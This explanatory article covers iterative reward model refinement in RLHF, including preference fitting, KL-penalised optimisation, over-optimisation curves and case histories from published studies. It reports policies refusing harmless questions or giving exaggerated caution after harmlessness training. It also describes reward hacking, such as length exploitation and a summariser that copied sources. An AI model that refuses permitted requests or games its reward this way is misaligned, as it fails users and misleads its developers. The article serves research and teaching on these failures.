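# Iterative reward model refinement: starting with a simple preference model and improving it over successive rounds

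## Background: how a reward model is trained, used and outgrown

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, an estimate of how highly people would rate the response. Developers use reward models to train language models on qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as the faithfulness of a summary or the helpfulness of an answer. People compare a modest number of responses, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train a language model to produce text that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the language model being trained is called the *policy*.

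A weakness of this arrangement is that the reward model learns from text an earlier model wrote, but the policy stops writing like that model as it trains. Iterative reward model refinement is meant to address this. Developers train a simple reward model, optimise the policy against it for a while, examine what the policy writes, ask people to judge the new text, and retrain the reward model. One pass through this sequence is called a *round*.

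### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a record of which response a judge chose. Ratings out of ten would carry more information per judgement, but they are less reliable. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, first asked for ratings from 1 to 10. They found that good labellers used the scale differently, and that their scores drifted during training as they grew used to the policy's changing output. That drift is a problem for any procedure in which judges repeatedly assess different text, and comparisons are less prone to it.

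To get from choices to scores, the reward model needs a rule that connects the two. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for paired comparisons:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses score the same, each has a 50% chance of being the judge's choice. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2.2 points higher has a 90% chance. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other.

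Training consists of adjusting $r$ until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. If $y_w$ is the response the judge chose and $y_l$ the one the judge passed over, the quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The loss on a pair is 0.105 if the model gave the judge's choice a 90% chance, and 2.30 if it gave that choice 10%. The slope of the loss determines how strongly a pair pushes the two scores apart, and its size is one minus the probability that the model gave the judge's choice. Pairs that the model already predicts well therefore hardly change it, while pairs that it gets confidently wrong push at almost full strength. As a result, a few hundred judgements on responses that the model scores wrongly can change it more than thousands on responses that it scores correctly.

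The loss depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score doesn't change it, so the absolute level is arbitrary and developers set it by convention. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, shift their scores so that human-written summaries average zero.

The formula also assumes that judges make random errors, which become rarer as the gap in quality widens. Real judges make mistakes even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Systematic bias is harder to handle. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for reinforcement learning from preferences, notes that the standard fit does not model such bias, which can lead to poor inferences about what people want. If judges favour confident-sounding answers, for example, the fitted model will score those answers more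 highly whether or not they are better.

### Training a policy against the score

With $r$ in hand, developers freeze it and train the policy to earn high scores, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that shifts probability towards better-scoring responses in small steps. The objective has two parts:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}\right]$$

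The policy is $\pi$, and $\rho$ is the *starting model*, usually a language model that developers have fine-tuned on human demonstrations. The average of the log ratio is the KL divergence between the two, in nats. It is zero when both models assign the same probability to every response, and it grows as the policy concentrates on text that the starting model would rarely produce. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

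Ziegler and colleagues give the penalty several jobs. It preserves some variety in the output, and it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which $r$ is valid. Without it, on a task that rewarded positive sentiment, their policy wrote strings of cheerful debris in which "easily easily easily" kept recurring. They also give the solution that an ideal optimiser would reach:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

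The policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by an exponential of the score. Halving $\beta$ squares the multiplier. Errors in $r$ affect the policy's behaviour through the same exponential. At $\beta = 0.5$, if the reward model overrates a response by 2 points, that response's multiplier is $e^4$, or about 55, times what it should be.

### Distribution shift and over-optimisation

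*Distribution shift* is the difference between the responses a reward model was trained on and those it now has to score. In the largest runs by Ziegler and colleagues, the policy generated two million responses during training while people supplied at most 60,000 labels, so the reward model had to extrapolate to score nearly all of them. How well it extrapolates depends on how much the new responses differ from the ones it was trained on.

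A reward model can fail on unfamiliar text even when no policy has been optimised against it. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained reward models only on machine-written responses and tested them on pairs of responses written by people. For a question about how US presidential elections work, the reward models strongly favoured a fluent response with wrong figures over a better one that admitted ignorance. The researchers suspect this was partly because the text was unfamiliar.

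Optimisation makes things worse because it shifts the policy's probability towards high-scoring responses, and a response can score highly because it is good or because $r$ overrates it. Early in training, the score rises mostly because the policy produces more good responses, but later it rises mostly because the policy produces more overrated ones. The policy is then *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score through a flaw in the reward rather than through better behaviour.

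*Over-optimisation* is the stage of training at which the proxy reward (the score from the reward model in use) still rises while quality, measured independently, falls. The independent measure may be fresh human comparisons or, in simulations, the score from a separate and usually much larger model that replaces the human judges. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with progressively weaker penalties and asked labellers to compare the results with reference summaries. Quality rose under light optimisation, but with further optimisation it fell short of the reward model's predictions, and eventually the scores ran opposite to human preference.

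Favouring longer text is a common flaw of this kind. The same researchers had labellers make small edits to improve summaries. When the edits also shortened the text, other human judges preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger of the team's two main reward models scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

### The loop, step by step

A round has four steps.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
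|---|---|---|
| Collect judgements | Prompts, with responses from the current policy and often from older models | Preference pairs |
| Train the reward model | The new pairs, usually together with all earlier ones | A scoring function $r$ |
| Optimise the policy | $r$, a value of $\beta$, the starting model, and many prompts without human labels | A new policy |
| Inspect | Samples from the new policy, their proxy scores, and an independent check of quality | Suspected flaws, and a decision to stop or to collect more judgements |

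In the first round, the responses to be judged come only from the starting model and perhaps from human writers. From the second round on, they come from a policy trained to score highly on the reward model, which makes it a good source of responses that the reward model overrates.

New responses are of little use without new judgements. *CroCo* (2026), a paper on preference tuning across languages, tested the effect of new responses while keeping the reward model fixed. It used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy directly on preference pairs, with the reward model in place of human judges. When the reward model labelled a set of pairs once, before training, the policy climbed about 0.6 above its baseline by step 200 and stayed there. When the policy kept writing new responses for the same reward model to score, it never moved more than 0.2 from the baseline. The paper's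 explanation is that scoring responses during training amplifies whatever the reward model over-weights. This is only one comparison with one reward model, but the result is expected, since a fixed reward model cannot correct its own errors.

### Two rounds of an invented example

Suppose the task is to answer factual questions, and a response has only two features: $c$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $L$, the length in hundreds of words. Judges care only about correctness, and they choose a correct answer over a wrong one 90% of the time, whatever the lengths. The reward model has the form $r = ac + bL$, and training fits $a$ and $b$.

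The first batch of questions happens to need a lot of explaining, and the starting model's correct answers run 170 words longer than its wrong ones. To match a 90% preference, the correct answer needs a lead of 2.2, so the fit must satisfy $a + 1.7b = 2.2$. One equation cannot settle two unknowns. The pair $a = 2.2$, $b = 0$ satisfies it, and so does $a = 0.5$, $b = 1.0$, with exactly the same loss on every pair collected so far. Say that training lands on the second:

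$$r = 0.5c + 1.0L$$

The policy now trains on a question that takes 100 words to answer properly. In 100 attempts, the starting model gives the short correct answer 99 times and a rambling, wrong 400-word answer once. The reward model scores the wrong answer $0 + 4.0 = 4.0$ and the correct one $0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5$. From this gap of 2.5, the reward model predicts that judges would prefer the wrong answer 92% of the time, when in fact they would choose the correct one 90% of the time.

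| Penalty $\beta$ | Correct answers | Mean proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 99% | 1.5 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 89% | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.4% | 4.0 | 4.6 |

The proxy reward climbs from row to row while the answers get worse. A developer who watched only the third column would think the run a success. (Real runs usually improve before they decline, because real reward models get a good deal right. This one has nothing useful left to teach on a question that the starting model already answers.)

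Suppose the developer stops at $\beta = 0.5$, reads some of the highest-scoring responses, and notices that they are long and wrong. The second round begins with pairs from this policy. It often produces both long wrong answers and short correct ones, so about 48 of every 100 random pairs will contain one of each. The starting model would have produced about 2 such pairs, and the over-trained policy in the last row fewer than 1, since almost all of its answers are long and wrong.

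Judges pick the correct answer in 90% of these pairs. The old reward model gave that choice a chance of under 8%, and its average loss on the new pairs is 2.33, far worse than the 0.69 of a coin toss. Retraining has to bring the loss down. In the new pairs the correct answer is 300 words shorter than the wrong one, which supplies a second equation, $a - 3b = 2.2$. Together with the first it leaves a single solution, $b = 0$ and $a = 2.2$:

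$$r = 2.2c$$

With a finite number of noisy judgements, the fit would only come close to this. If the developer trains again from the same starting model with the same $\beta$ of 0.5, the ideal policy writes the long wrong answer about once in 8,000 responses.

The repair came from the contrast between the two batches. Another thousand pairs like the early ones would have left the first equation unchanged. The new pairs alone would not have been enough either, because $a = 5.2$, $b = 1.0$ also satisfies the second equation. A developer who threw the early pairs away could therefore have ended up with a reward model that still rewarded length. The repair also required judges who did not favor long answers, because otherwise the second round would have confirmed the mistake.

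### Where the loop came from

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind applied the method to Atari games and simulated robots. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip. The agent acted, people compared clips of its recent behaviour, and the reward model updated, all at the same time rather than in separate rounds.

The researchers removed parts of the system one at a time to find out which mattered. In one test, they gathered every comparison at the start of training, and the results were poor. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played endless volleys. The researchers concluded that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and that human feedback needs to be gathered throughout training. Careless judging cannot explain the failure,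 because the comparisons in this test came from a program that consulted the game's real score. However, the setting exaggerates the problem, because these agents began by acting at random and later behaved very differently, whereas a language model starts out competent.

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to language in 2019, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and again compared offline with online label collection. In the *offline* condition, they used only judgements of the starting model's text. In the *online* condition, they kept collecting labels as the policy trained and retrained the reward model 19 times after the first fit, each time from scratch on all the data collected so far. For continuing a story in a cheerful or descriptive style, 5,000 comparisons were enough, and the two conditions performed similarly. For summaries, with 60,000 labels, judges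 preferred the online policy 64% of the time on Reddit posts and 65% on news articles, according to the paper's table of human evaluations, although the introduction gives 71% for Reddit.

Those figures are tentative because the researchers could not afford to repeat runs with human labellers, and their 60,000-label Reddit model beat the 30,000-label one in only 40% of comparisons. The online policy had also become what they call a "smart copier", copying whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. Labellers preferred its output to human-written summaries by a wide margin, perhaps because copying is quick to check and copied sentences are usually true. Continuous collection had made it hard to monitor the labellers, and nobody noticed the copying in time. As a middle course, the researchers recommended collecting a batch of labels, training the reward model,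 optimising the policy with the reward model frozen, then collecting the next batch from the new policy.

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues, an overlapping team, switched to collecting comparisons in batches for summaries of Reddit posts. They alternated between sending large sets of comparisons to labellers and retraining on all the data collected so far. The training set grew from about 10,800 comparisons for the first reward model to about 65,000 for the last. They call this method "offline", but the 2019 paper uses that word only for judging text from the starting model alone. After a correction for length, labellers preferred summaries from their largest policy to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

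It is impossible to tell how much of that success came from the batches, because the team also used larger models and trained its labellers much more closely. It also admits that it had no systematic plan for which policies to sample from. In 2022, Bai and colleagues ran a controlled test of repeated collection on language models, comparing policies trained on equal amounts of data with and without the later rounds.

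## The first reward model: what to keep simple and what not to

Developers who plan several rounds have good reason not to perfect the first reward model, since the policy will soon write text unlike anything the reward model was trained on. They can keep the first model simple in four ways: few comparisons, few reward signals, a plain form (a pretrained language model that outputs one number), or a small network. The first three make the first round easy to run and revise. A small network is riskier, because training it on new judgements can correct what it has learned but cannot make it larger.

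### Few comparisons

Because the first comparisons all concern text from the starting model, additional pairs mostly sharpen the scoring of ordinary responses.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how quickly the returns from more comparisons diminish. A 70-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for human judges and labelled pairs of responses from one fixed language model, much as in a first round. They trained proxy reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, then used each proxy to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses and recorded the highest gold reward its picks reached. For every proxy size, this peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On such a curve, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons brings about 80%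 of the gain of going from 600 to 6,000, but takes fifty times as many additional judgements.

Their explanation treats the quality of each response as a random draw from a normal distribution. Comparisons carry no information about responses that nobody compared, so a policy can do no better than pick the best response among those in the data. With $M$ comparisons, that limits the gain over the starting model to

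$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread in quality and $p$ is the share of all responses that could serve as answers to a given prompt. The best of many draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

Two features of the study limit how far its results apply to the loop. The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest dataset covers only two prompts and the curve may partly reflect the range of topics. The theory also assumes that whoever selects the pairs knows nothing about the quality of the responses. That fits a first round, but in later rounds developers can select pairs that the reward model probably gets wrong, and Aouad and colleagues leave that case to future work. Still, the curve is a reason to save part of the labelling budget for later rounds.

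Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, describes contracts in which a vendor delivers comparisons in weekly batches over about six weeks. The first weeks are mainly for calibration, and teams expect to throw out more of the early batches because of quality problems.

With fewer comparisons, a team can take more care over each one. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a paper on a series of open reward models, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) test several ways of labelling. Their seed model averaged 71.0 points across a set of benchmarks. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised the average by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when annotators also had notes on what a good answer to each prompt should contain, and to 3.2 under a full protocol with search engines for checking facts and tools for running code. In a separate test,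 another 12 million public pairs without such curation did not improve on the seed model.

### Few signals and a plain score

A first reward can consist of one learned score and perhaps one or two explicit rules. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a recent example from Amazon, describes training a 106-billion-parameter model in eight stages, with RLHF last because a learned reward is especially easy to game. For that stage, the team used an open 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, without collecting new judgements, and added one rule, a penalty that grows linearly with excess length. On Arena-Hard v2, where a language model judges responses against those of an older GPT-4, the win rate rose from 83% to 89% on difficult prompts and from 39% to 53% on creative writing.

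Their trials also showed where one learned score is not enough. On a set of varied and complex instructions, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. They kept instruction-following and agentic prompts out of this stage because the reward model could not reliably detect whether a response met complex constraints. They had trained those skills earlier, using programs that check results and a language model that grades against a rubric. A first round can likewise use the learned score only for qualities that can't be checked more directly.

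Explicit rules are easy to read and change, but they can interact badly with a learned score. The Rufus-Air penalty lowers the score of an overlong response only if that score is positive. Since the score's zero point is arbitrary, the rule may penalize long answers to one kind of prompt but not equally long answers to another. Preferred responses averaged 17.1 in one of the team's candidate datasets and −4.2 in another.

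To build a reward model, developers usually replace the next-word output of a pretrained language model with a layer that produces one number, then fine-tune the whole network on the preference pairs, often in a single pass. More elaborate versions don't reliably do better. Liu and colleagues compared reward models built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and every variant with a modified loss had a lower average score than the plain one. They caution that this may not hold for other model families.

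Some problems with the plain score have a remedy that leaves the reward model alone. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained a 2-billion-parameter policy with PPO on the raw score. The score kept rising, but after one pass through the data the policy beat its starting model in only 0.1% of comparisons, after a correction for length. They then replaced the raw score with

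$$r_{\text{RL}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is again the logistic function and $y_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference response to the same prompt. This is the probability, according to the reward model, that a judge would prefer the policy's response to the reference. The win rate was now 71%. Subtracting the reference score removes the arbitrary zero, and the upper limit of 1 caps what the policy can earn from any one response. The reward model still ranks an overrated response too highly, so the mistake remains for later judgements to correct.

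A model with one output is *pointwise*, meaning that it scores each response separately even though it was trained on pairs. A *pairwise* model compares two responses directly and predicts which is better, but it takes more compute to run. According to *RewardAnything* (2025), the compute needed grows in proportion to the number of responses for pointwise scoring and with the square of that number for pairwise comparison. For example, 16 responses to a prompt require 16 pointwise evaluations or 120 pairwise ones. The extra compute matters most when the model writes out its reasoning before each judgment. To reduce it, *IRPM* (2026) develops a pointwise model that writes out its reasoning. A pairwise model can also rank A above B, B above C and C above A, which leaves no best response to train the policy toward.

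*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how developers used both kinds of reward model to improve a chat model over repeated rounds. They trained a pointwise and a pairwise model from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. They used only the pointwise scores to train the policy, but used both models to compute win rates when choosing between finished policies. The pairwise model is therefore a check on reward hacking, though only a partial one, because both models learned from the same judgements and may share their errors.

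### The size of the network and where it starts

Bai and colleagues trained reward models at seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose roughly in line with the logarithms of both the number of comparisons and the number of parameters. Data cannot always substitute for size, however, because more data will not help a network that cannot represent what judges care about.

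In the invented task, judges care only whether an answer is correct. If the network is too small to recognise correctness, it may only be able to measure length, so that $r = bL$. In the first batch, correct answers were 170 words longer than wrong ones, and the best fit is $b = 1.3$. In the second, they were 300 words shorter, and the best fit is $b = -0.7$. With equal numbers of each, the best compromise is about $b = -0.18$. Its average loss is 0.67, barely better than the 0.69 of a coin toss, whereas a model that recognised correctness would reach 0.33. Doubling both batches leaves $b$ unchanged. Retraining therefore switches the reward model from rewarding length to rewarding brevity, and the next policy will learn to cut its answers short. The warning sign is a training loss that stays well above what disagreement among the judges can explain.

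Real networks fail less completely, but Liu and colleagues' results show a similar pattern. They trained reward models of several sizes on the same 26 million pairs and tested them on seven benchmarks. One of these, RM-Bench, separates a response's content from its style. The response with the more elaborate style is the better one in its easy pairs and the worse one in its hard pairs.

| Starting network | Average of seven benchmarks | RM-Bench, easy pairs | RM-Bench, hard pairs |
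|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 70.9 | 90.3% | 54.8% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 75.2 | 93.0% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 77.8 | 92.1% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 79.3 | 91.9% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 85.8 | 97.0% | 86.5% |

The smallest Qwen model does almost as well as the largest on the easy pairs, but it is close to guessing on the hard pairs, even after training on 26 million comparisons. A policy in training can exploit this weakness, because writing in a more elaborate style is easier than writing a better answer.

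Some evidence also favours small networks. The 1.7-billion-parameter model in the table has a higher average score than the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion parameters and scored 73.8, so good data can make up for a large difference in size. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) found that networks of different sizes converged in quality as the training data grew. But *MOSLIM* (2025), which compared reward models of 7, 57 and 72 billion parameters, found that the advantage of the larger ones increased with the complexity of the preference data. These results are compatible if a small network can learn broad preferences from enough data but not fine distinctions.

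A reward model also needs capacity to combine several goals in one score. When Bai and colleagues trained reward models mainly on helpfulness or mainly on harmlessness, the models did much worse than chance on the other quality. Training on a mixture of the two datasets fixed this, and larger models learned both qualities better and were less sensitive to the proportions of the mixture. Larger reward models were also more robust when policies were trained against them.

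The choice of pretrained network can matter as much as its size. In the table, the Llama model scores 6.5 points higher than the Qwen model of the same size, a larger difference than the one between the Qwen models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. A high benchmark score does not guarantee that a reward model will suit the policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that results after PPO dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy or had been trained on different kinds of prompts. Chang and colleagues made good progress with a Qwen reward model and a GLM policy, so a mismatch does not always prevent improvement, but they had no matched reward model for comparison. A team training its own first reward model can avoid this uncertainty by starting from a model in the same family as the policy.

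### What held-out accuracy tells a developer

Before using a reward model, developers usually test it on comparisons held out of its training. This measures how well the model predicts the choices of a particular group of judges on a particular kind of text. Bai and colleagues found that their own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. On the same sample, the reward model predicted the crowdworkers' choices better than the researchers did, so it had learned that group's habits, good or bad.

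Accuracy also depends on which system produced the responses. The team's last reward model, trained on data from every round, was right on 74% of pairs from the starting model, 70% of pairs from a system that generated several responses and kept the highest-scoring one, and 67% of pairs from policies trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers think accuracy fell because good responses are harder to tell apart. A first-round test contains only pairs from the starting model, so it overstates how accurate the reward model will be in later rounds.

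Above a modest level, better test results may not produce better policies. In the PPO experiments of *RewardBench 2*, reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good policies, and benchmark score roughly predicted policy quality only among the weaker models. Accuracy also ignores the size of the gaps between rewards. If a developer divides every reward by 100, the ranking and the accuracy stay the same, but $e^{r/\beta}$ becomes almost equal for all responses and the policy hardly changes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) therefore reports the variance of the rewards as well as accuracy, and it measures accuracy separately on the policy's own outputs and on responses from other sources.

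Held-out accuracy is most useful for rejecting a reward model that has plainly failed. Accuracy on each type of pair, such as pairs where the judge chose the shorter response, is more informative than the average. But neither measure can reveal a kind of response that is entirely missing from the comparisons, because the held-out pairs lack it too.

### A labelling rule that left a gap

Bai and colleagues ran into such a gap when training an assistant to be both helpful and harmless. For the helpfulness data, crowdworkers asked the model for assistance and chose the better of two responses at each turn. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the *more harmful* response, and the conversation continued from that response. The researchers adopted this rule so that workers could fully explore the model's weaknesses, which suited their other research. The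 first batch contained 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

Many early policies gave the same exaggerated replies to any remotely sensitive question, and recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Compared with the scores of responses in the comparison data, the policy's scores were still within the usual range on helpfulness prompts but had reached the upper extreme on harmlessness prompts. The researchers concluded that training had over-optimised harmlessness while helpfulness still had room to improve.

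They traced the problem to the labelling rule. Because workers always continued with the worse response, every turn after the first took place in a conversation that was already going wrong. The response they passed over counted as the better one, but it was often only less bad; as Lambert points out, the preferred response in a pair need not be good in absolute terms. A flat refusal such as "I can't answer that" does well in these comparisons, and a policy can produce one just by recognising that a request is harmful. A better reply might explain why the request is harmful and try to talk the person out of it. The researchers called a model that could do this a "hostage negotiator". Their data contained almost no such replies, so the reward model had little basis for scoring them above a refusal, and training did little to steer the policy towards them.

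More comparisons under the same rule would not have closed the gap. But when early versions of the experiment asked workers to choose the less harmful response, some found it confusing to provoke harmful behaviour while also picking the least harmful reply, and they made mistakes. The researchers partly solved the problem by training the policy on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. This shifted the balance between the two goals but gave the reward model no new information about good replies to harmful requests. The later data also helped little, since the second batch included only 2,000 harmlessness comparisons and the last, gathered from weekly updated policies, included none. The researchers recommended that future work have workers choose the best available response.

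The diagnosis is plausible, but the team did not test it by training on equal amounts of data under the two labelling rules. A similar failure still appears in research that uses HH-RLHF, the public dataset from this project. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), policies that gave harmlessness a high weight refused harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, but a reward model not used in training penalised them. The problem did not appear on a second dataset, BeaverTails, where the prompts are harmful and refusing is the right response.

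## Optimising for one round and knowing when to stop

Once developers have a first reward model, they have to decide how far to optimise the policy against it before collecting new judgements. Stopping too early leaves part of what the reward model has learned unused, while over-optimisation makes the policy's responses worse.

### How quality rises and falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the decline that earlier teams had noticed. Tracing a whole curve takes more judgements than most projects can buy from people, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response it scored higher as the better one. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels, optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies, and recorded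 the gold model's score as each policy moved away from the starting model.

They optimised the proxy reward with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the policy's weights, and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the weights alone. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ responses to each prompt and the system returns the one with the highest proxy reward. This shifts the distribution of responses by a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 6 nats for 1,000 responses and 10 nats for 60,000.

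Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and set the gold reward to zero at $d = 0$. Averaged over many prompts, the gold reward followed these formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

In both formulas, $a$ governs the gain and $b$ governs the loss that builds up as $d$ grows, though their values differ between the two methods. The researchers found the formulas by trying out curves, without a theory that predicted them. But they chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The other formula can't hold very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

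The peaks lie where the slopes are zero. For best-of-$n$ the slope is $a - 2bd$, so the gold reward peaks at $d = a/2b$, where it equals $a^2/4b$. (A caption in the paper's appendix gives $a/2b$ as the maximum gold score, but that is the position of the peak. Its height is $a^2/4b$.) For reinforcement learning the slope is $a - b - b\log d$, which gives

$$d^{*} = e^{\,a/b-1}, \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^{*}) = b\,d^{*}$$

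The whole gain is gone when $\log d = a/b$, which is $e$, or about 2.7, times as far out as the peak. With the invented coefficients $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the reinforcement learning curve runs as follows:

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 100 | 4.2 |
| 20.1 (peak) | 403 | 5.0 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 3.1 |
| 54.6 | 2,981 | 0 |

Under this formula, stopping before the peak loses less of the gain than overshooting it by the same factor. A policy that stops at half the peak distance keeps $(1+\log 2)/2$, or 85%, of the peak gain, whatever the coefficients, while one that goes twice as far as the peak keeps only 61%. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies should err on the early side. In runs without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so half the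 distance corresponds to about half the steps. As in the invented example, stopping early also gives judges more informative pairs in the next round.

The curves describe averages, and single prompts can behave differently. One prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 responses was "A sponge". The best of 100 was about a tornado, which raised the proxy reward from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold reward from 0.48 to −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and its gold reward of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's, so the gold model's scores were imperfect too.

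The researchers link $a$ and $b$ to two kinds of error. Suppose the proxy reward is the true quality plus independent random noise, both normally distributed. Choosing responses with high scores then also selects for lucky noise, and each extra point of proxy reward brings on average only

$$\frac{\text{Var}(\text{quality})}{\text{Var}(\text{quality})+\text{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points of quality. This kind of error makes the gain smaller than the proxy reward predicts, which lowers $a$, but it can't make quality fall. They attribute the fall, and most of $b$, to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the link between score and quality weakens.

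Methods such as DPO show the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) replaces the gold reward with win rates judged by GPT-4 and finds that the reinforcement learning formula fits these win rates with half the error of a quadratic function of the KL divergence.

### What moves the peak

In the reinforcement learning runs, $a$ was nearly the same for every size of reward model, while $b$ fell smoothly as the number of parameters grew. Small changes in $b$ have a large effect on the peak because $a/b$ appears in an exponent. With $a = 1$, lowering $b$ from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the peak from $d = 20.1$ to $d = 54.6$ and raises its height from 5.0 to 10.9.

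More comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation, though $a$ and $b$ showed no clear trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data didn't help. Averaged over model sizes, the validation loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four, but 0.655 after a single pass through 8,000 different comparisons.

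Aouad and colleagues later proposed a rule that connects the amount of data to the distance. Their bound on the gain from $M$ comparisons, with $K$ for the KL divergence that the developer allows, is in full

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Further optimisation can still bring improvement while $K$ is the smaller term. Once the other term is smaller, the amount of data limits improvement, and optimising further only risks exploiting the proxy's errors. The limit on $K$ should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify raising it by only about 2.3 nats.

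The rule is hard to apply to PPO. The experiments behind it used best-of-$n$ sampling and an idealised reweighting of fixed samples, without training a policy. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for a similar improvement, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for another. The trend with data was also less exact under realistic labelling. According to the abstract, the formula explains 97% to 99% of the variation, but that range covers only the runs with noiseless labels. When random judging errors changed about a third of the labels, the formula explained between 94.7% and 96.3%.

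A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher level, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. Policies trained with and without a KL penalty had about the same gold reward at a given distance from the starting model, so a stronger penalty worked much like stopping earlier. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

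### Why a real project has no such curve

A project with human judges has no gold model to score every checkpoint. It also can't reuse another project's coefficients, because they depend on the reward model, the data and the optimisation method.

A developer also cannot safely fit the first part of the curve and extrapolate. At $d = 5$, with $a = 1$, the gold reward is 2.6 if $b$ is 0.30 and 3.4 if $b$ is 0.20. With a modest number of human judgements, noise could easily hide that difference, but the first curve peaks at a KL divergence of 106 nats and the second at 2,981.

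The proxy reward, which takes no extra work to track, shows no peak. Bai and colleagues found that it rose roughly in a straight line with $d$ for much of training, and Gao and colleagues found that it kept rising in a similar way while the gold reward fell.

Even a complete synthetic curve would leave out the effect of human judges' mistakes, since the gold model is only a stand-in for those judges. If human judges favour answers that merely look right, a real policy can exploit that.

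### Comparing snapshots with human judges

The most direct substitute is to save copies of the policy during training and have people compare their responses. When Bai and colleagues did this with their 52-billion-parameter policies, crowdworkers' preferences showed large improvements over the starting model, but not by the amount the reward model predicted. The researchers attributed a significant part of the mismatch to distribution shift.

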